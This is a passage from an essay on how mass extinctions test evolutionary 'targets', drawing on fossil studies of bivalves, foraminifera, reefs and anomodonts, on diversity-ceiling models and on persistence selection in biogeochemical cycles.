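Raup later asked whether species die out because of bad genes or bad luck, and described three possibilities. In a "field of bullets", species die at random. In a "fair game", the species better adapted to ordinary conditions survive. In "wanton extinction", some traits improve a species' chances, but those traits did not evolve for that purpose and do not matter in ordinary times. Raup leaned toward wanton extinction.

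In 1986, David Jablonski compared the traits that helped clams and snails survive before and during the end-Cretaceous mass extinction, using fossils from the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of North America. For most of the last 16 million years of the Cretaceous, genera lasted longer if they contained many species or if those species had wide ranges. Species also lasted longer if their larvae fed while drifting in the sea, which let them spread. None of these traits helped during the mass extinction, when genera were more likely to survive if they lived in many regions, even if each of their species had a small range.

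For example, a snail genus with twenty species along one coast would normally be safer than a genus with two species on different continents. In a global catastrophe, the second might be safer, because it is more likely to live somewhere that escapes the worst damage. Its wide range is not an adaptation to asteroid impacts. It may not even be a trait of individual snails, in which case selection among them could not have favoured it directly.

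Later work has broadly supported the idea that the criteria for survival change in mass extinctions, though results differ between groups and events. *How predictable are mass extinction events?* found that survival patterns at the end-Permian, end-Triassic and end-Cretaceous each differed from those in the other periods it examined. In *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, Ying, Monteiro and colleagues identify darkness and body size as two of the factors that may have mattered after the impact. The criteria do not change completely, since a wide geographic range for the whole genus seems to help in ordinary times as well.

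Natural selection continued through all of these events, because Lewontin's three conditions still held. But the fitness landscape changed suddenly, and many populations shrank too quickly to adapt. Being able to adapt to constant conditions, as Lenski's bacteria did, didn't protect them once they had left their basin of attraction. Selection can't prepare a lineage for an event that happens once in tens of millions of years, except by accident.

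### Is there a ceiling on the number of species?

The simplest target for life as a whole is a certain number of species. In the late 1970s, Jack Sepkoski proposed that the diversity of marine animals follows a logistic curve:

*dD/dt = rD(1 − D/K).*

D is the number of groups (such as families), r is the rate at which that number grows when it is small, and K is the ceiling. Near the ceiling, new groups have little room, so groups die out as fast as others arise. K is the attractor, and every positive starting value of D is in its basin. If r is 0.3 per million years and an extinction reduces D to 20% of K, D returns to 90% of K in about 12 million years.

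A model with a single diversity ceiling did not fit the whole fossil record, because diversity rose again after a long plateau. Sepkoski therefore divided marine animals into three large, competing assemblages, each with its own growth rate and ceiling. The revised model fits the record much better, but its additional adjustable parameters make a good fit weaker evidence for a ceiling.

Recovery from an extinction is weak evidence for a ceiling on diversity too, because extinctions only push diversity down, and unlimited growth would also bring it back past its old level. If there is a ceiling, growth should slow as diversity approaches it, and diversity should fall after overshooting it.

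Bivalves produced new genera unusually quickly just after the end-Cretaceous extinction and more slowly since. *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes a model by James Valentine and Timothy Walker that would explain this slowdown. In the model, the environment is a mosaic of cells, and a new species succeeds only if it lands on an empty one. As the cells fill up, most new species fail, but random extinctions keep emptying a few cells, so some new species still succeed. A mass extinction empties many cells at once and sets off another burst of new species.

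However, large groups of animals rarely stay at a plateau for long. Edie, Collins and Jablonski (2025), in *The end-Cretaceous mass extinction restructured functional diversity*, counted 438 genera of marine bivalves just before the extinction, 172 that survived it, and 1,349 today. Living shells are easier to find than fossil ones, which exaggerates the increase. But the Cretaceous count covers about six million years rather than a single moment, which understates it. If there is a limit on the number of bivalve genera, either it has risen or the number was far below it in the Cretaceous.

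There is better evidence of limits on the number of genera within particular ways of life. Edie and colleagues found that bivalves have evolved 12 new or regained ways of life since the extinction, and none of these has more than six genera, although most are over 28 million years old. Most of the ways of life that had few genera before the extinction still have few. This may be because these ways of life can support only a few genera, or because their lineages form new genera slowly.

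So a fixed number of species is a doubtful target. "At least as many as before the extinction" is a better one, since marine diversity has eventually passed that level after each of the five major mass extinctions. But natural selection may contribute little to this recovery. In Valentine and Walker's model, diversity would level off in the same way even if the species that filled the cells were no better adapted than the ones they replaced.

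### Ways of life that survived

Paleontologists can also test trait targets on fossils by grouping animals according to how they lived. Edie, Jablonski and Valentine (2018), in *Contrasting responses of functional diversity to major losses in taxonomic diversity*, sorted bivalves by how they feed, move and attach themselves, and by where they live relative to the sea floor. Of the 567 possible combinations, bivalves used 52 in the periods studied.

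The end-Permian extinction removed 76% of bivalve genera but at most one of 17 bivalve ways of life. The end-Cretaceous extinction removed 64% of genera but at most two of 30 ways of life. In the 2025 study, which used more data, bivalves lost 61% of their genera and 22% of their families in the end-Cretaceous extinction, but only two of 37 ways of life.

Random losses would have eliminated more ways of life. Edie and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each picking 172 survivors at random from the 438 genera. In 96% of them, at least three ways of life disappeared, nearly always ones with few genera. If each genus has a 61% chance of dying, a way of life with two genera has a 37% chance of disappearing. Yet in the actual extinction, every way of life with ten or fewer genera survived.

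The two ways of life that disappeared each had more than ten members, so random losses would have eliminated either one less than 0.5% of the time. Both belonged to the rudists, large bivalves that may have obtained food from algae living in their tissues. (If rudists only filtered food from the water, just one way of life disappeared.) Many rudists lived only in narrow parts of the tropics. The field of bullets model therefore fails, because rare ways of life survived more often than it predicts and the rudists fared worse than it predicts.

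It is less clear what protected the rare ways of life. Neither feeding method, mobility nor diversity of ancestry predicted which ways of life would lose the most genera. Edie and colleagues suggest that wide geographic ranges or tolerant physiology may explain the pattern. If so, ways of life survived because some of the animals that practised them also had a useful trait, not because the way of life itself helped in a crisis.

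These results depend on broad categories. Edie and colleagues note in the 2018 paper that researchers found larger losses when they divided ways of life more finely, or when they counted a group as extinct whenever it was missing from the next layer of rock. In the 2025 study, one genus counted as a survivor if all of a family's known genera disappeared but the family turned up later. That is reasonable, because the family must have survived somewhere, but it assumes that the hidden survivors kept the same way of life.

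Results for other marine animals are mixed. Woods (2025) found no drop in the functional diversity of marine invertebrates worldwide at the end of the Cretaceous. But Murphy, Penny and colleagues (2025) found in *Changes in metazoan functional diversity across the Cambrian Radiation* that functional richness in Siberia kept falling for about five million years after the Sinsk extinction, roughly 513.5 million years ago, while the number of groups rebounded. *Loss of functional diversity drives homogenization in Cretaceous* (2025) reports that specialist bryozoans (small colonial animals) became rare at one site in Denmark after the end-Cretaceous extinction, and that the later community did not resemble any of the earlier ones.

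### Ways of life that evolved again

Ways of life that disappeared and then evolved again are better evidence of a basin of attraction than ways of life that survived. If some deep burrowers live through a catastrophe, the target "deep burrowers exist" has the same weakness as the bottle cap, because the system never left the target states and so didn't have to return to them.

Ways of life have been lost and then evolved again in several cases. According to a study cited by Edie and colleagues, as many as 17 ways of life disappeared on land in the end-Triassic extinction, and most soon returned in new or surviving lineages. The study's estimate that 96% of genera died out is so high that many survivors may not have been found as fossils. The end-Cretaceous extinction eliminated whole groups of fast-swimming fish, and other fish soon evolved to replace them. Scallops also lost the ability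 to swim and later regained it.

But a particular family usually does not regain a way of life it has lost. Edie and colleagues found 16 cases in which a bivalve family survived the end-Cretaceous extinction but lost one of its ways of life, and only two families have regained what they lost. Other families may have taken up those ways of life first. The rudists' two ways of life have not reappeared in 66 million years, although suitable warm, shallow seas have returned. Rudists had been separate from all other bivalves for at least 200 million years when they died out, and no surviving bivalve grew in a similar way. The basin of attraction for living like a rudist may have contained only rudists and their close relatives.

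Living with algae in a looser sense has a wider basin. Bivalves have independently evolved this partnership in each of the three eras since animals became common. All the lineages that had it at the end of the Permian died out, as did all those that had it at the end of the Cretaceous. The living giant clams, which evolved it most recently, are also under threat. Edie and colleagues call the partnership a "fatal attractor". Selection repeatedly leads bivalves to it because the algae provide food, but environmental change then wipes those bivalves out, so in Krakovna and Kumar's terms, bivalves achieve this target but don't fix it.

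### Shells that evolved again

Planktonic foraminifera are single-celled organisms that drift in the sea and build chalky shells with several chambers. They leave so many fossils that paleontologists can follow changes in shape almost continuously. Before the end-Cretaceous mass extinction, many had flattened shells with a keel, a thickened ridge around the edge. Only a few species survived the extinction, and these were small and simple. Keeled shells evolved again within a few million years, died out in the Eocene, and evolved a third time in the Miocene. The second and third sets look so alike that paleontologists long put many of them in the same genus.

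This is one of the best cases for a trait target. Twice, a disturbance removed the form worldwide and evolution produced it again from simpler ancestors. Those ancestors may also have been more varied than the fossils suggest, since DNA from living species indicates that foraminifera from the sea floor, as well as surviving drifting species, recolonized the surface ocean. Spines, which help foraminifera catch prey, returned almost at once, while partnerships with algae took about four million years.

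However, all foraminifera of this kind build their shells by adding one chamber after another, and there may be few ways to vary such a shell. As Powell argued about convergence in living species, inherited mechanisms can make an outcome repeat without giving it a wide basin of attraction. Nobody is sure what a keel is for, so it is hard to show that selection favoured it each time it evolved.

Other shells recovered their variety without such close repetition. *Morphological disparity across the K-Pg boundary in mollusk shells* compared the range of bivalve shapes before and after the end-Cretaceous extinction. The range shrank in most ecological groups, and all but one of those groups regained their earlier range within about ten million years.

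Ammonites are the clearest case of failed recovery. These relatives of squid, which had coiled and often elaborate shells, died out in the end-Cretaceous extinction, while the similar-looking nautiloids survived. Nautiloids then evolved a wider range of shapes, but never filled the range that ammonites had occupied. The walls between nautiloids' shell chambers are simpler than those of ammonites, which may have limited the shell shapes they could evolve.

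### Dominance that changed hands for good

Evolution looks least likely to return to a target after a mass extinction if the target is a particular balance between groups. Brachiopods are two-shelled filter feeders that resemble bivalves but are not closely related to them. They were more diverse than bivalves before the end-Permian extinction, and although they still exist, bivalves have been more diverse for the 250 million years since. *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods* argues that competition from bivalves did not cause the brachiopods' decline.

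The animals that build reefs have changed several times. The tabulate and rugose corals died out at the end of the Permian. Modern stony corals appeared in the Triassic from a separate lineage, and rudists covered large areas of tropical sea floor in the Cretaceous before they too died out. *Reefal regions were biodiversity hotspots throughout the Phanerozoic* finds that regions with reefs have been rich in species for most of the history of animals. Life has repeatedly reached the target of a reef full of animals, even though earlier builders such as the rugose corals are extinct.

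On land, the main plant-eaters of the late Permian were anomodonts, stocky therapsids that often had tusks. Some survived the end-Permian extinction and diversified again. But in *Global Taxonomic Diversity of Anomodonts (Tetrapoda, Therapsida) and the Terrestrial Rock Record*, Fröbisch (2008) found that their diversity declined from the middle Permian to the late Triassic, after correcting for the amount of rock available. Dinosaurs later became the main large plant-eaters, followed by mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction. Large plant-eaters kept evolving, but each time from a different group. The anomodonts' decline began before the end-Permian extinction, so the extinction wasn't the only reason they were replaced.

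Bivalves show that a temporary setback can have lasting effects. Edie and colleagues simulated how many genera each way of life would have today if genera had accumulated at random from the survivors. Ten ways of life had more genera than expected, 23 had fewer and 14 were within the expected range. Their ranking by number of genera is very different from the ranking before the extinction, although most of the richest ways of life then are still among the richest now.

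For most ways of life, at least half of today's genera belong to families that already lived that way when the extinction ended. These early families seem to have kept newcomers out. This resembles the mice with two basins, where a random cull could change which gene variant took over. Once a different group has become common, the same ecology can keep it common. If the target is defined as dominance by a particular group, mass extinctions push life from one basin to another.

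### Survival, and who is there to see it

*Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* reports that about four billion species have evolved and about 99% of them are extinct. Only about 5% of these extinctions happened during the five great mass extinctions. If the target is the continued existence of a given species, evolution nearly always fails, mostly outside mass extinctions. Life of some kind has nevertheless continued for about 3.5 billion years.

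Life's survival of mass extinctions is less impressive than it sounds. Even after the end-Permian extinction, about 90 orders and more than 220 families of marine animals remained, and bacteria can live in places no animal could. If a disaster gives each of 1,000 species a 1% chance of survival, independently of the others, the chance that they all die is about one in 23,000. Life can therefore outlast many disasters through numbers and variety alone, without any tendency to return to an earlier state. The risks are not independent, though, because a disaster that boiled the oceans would kill nearly everything at once.

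There is also survivor bias. Suppose life has started on a thousand planets, and on each it has only a 1% chance of lasting long enough for anyone to study fossils. On about ten planets, someone digs up an unbroken record of life that is billions of years long. If the chance were 99%, they would dig up the same kind of record on about 990. Everyone who can look finds that life survived, so the fact that it survived here can't tell us which kind of universe we live in. (Some philosophers would count our existence as evidence for the universe with more observers, but this is disputed.)

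The recovery of particular traits is much better evidence about evolution than the survival of life as a whole, because it is much less affected by survivor bias. Humans could not have existed if all animals had died at the end-Permian, but they could have existed if scallops had never swum again or foraminifera had never regained their keels.

### Selection for lasting longer

Some biologists think that life as a whole might become better at surviving through a kind of selection. The usual objection is that natural selection needs a population of things that reproduce, and there is only one biosphere. Ford Doolittle has replied that selection can also act on things that merely last for different lengths of time. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* explains that some of these things may happen to acquire changes that make them more durable, so the ones that remain after a long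 time will tend to have such changes. *Survival of the Systems*, by Lenton, Kohler and colleagues, applies the same idea to ecosystems and societies. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process".

*Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* (Boyle, Moody and colleagues, 2025) models how this might work for the cycles that keep nutrients available to living things. In the model, four species convert an imaginary nutrient between three chemical forms. Species A and B recycle it by one route, and C, D and B by another. By-products of A and B slowly use up a store of another substance. When the store runs out, the climate changes abruptly, species C can no longer grow well, and the first cycle displaces the second.

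Whether this happens depends on timing. With every other setting the same, the first cycle won when the climate processes were ten times slower than the biological ones, but nothing changed when they were twenty times slower. Natural selection within each species never favoured the genes of one cycle over those of the other. The first cycle won because of a side effect on the climate that was unrelated to how well its species were adapted.

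This mechanism works in the model, and it may have parallels in Earth's history. Boyle and colleagues suggest the rise of oxygen about 2.3 billion years ago, when microbes that released oxygen made most of the planet uninhabitable for many of their rivals. But they roughly guess that the chance of all the necessary steps occurring together is one in 20, and they expect the process to matter only in rare, major upheavals. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* discusses another difficulty. Cycles don't have offspring that differ slightly from them, so selection may soon run out of alternatives.

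The cycle that lasts also doesn't have to be good for life. In the simulations, the first cycle prevailed, and this left less of the nutrient in circulation. The model therefore gives no reason to think that the biosphere becomes more habitable over time or would return to a habitable state after a disturbance.

A related proposal is that life repeatedly pushes the climate to the limit of what it can tolerate, suffers a mass extinction and recovers, until it happens to reach a stable arrangement. Boyle and colleagues point out that this assumes none of the earlier extinctions killed all life. If one had, no observers would have evolved on that planet to propose the theory.
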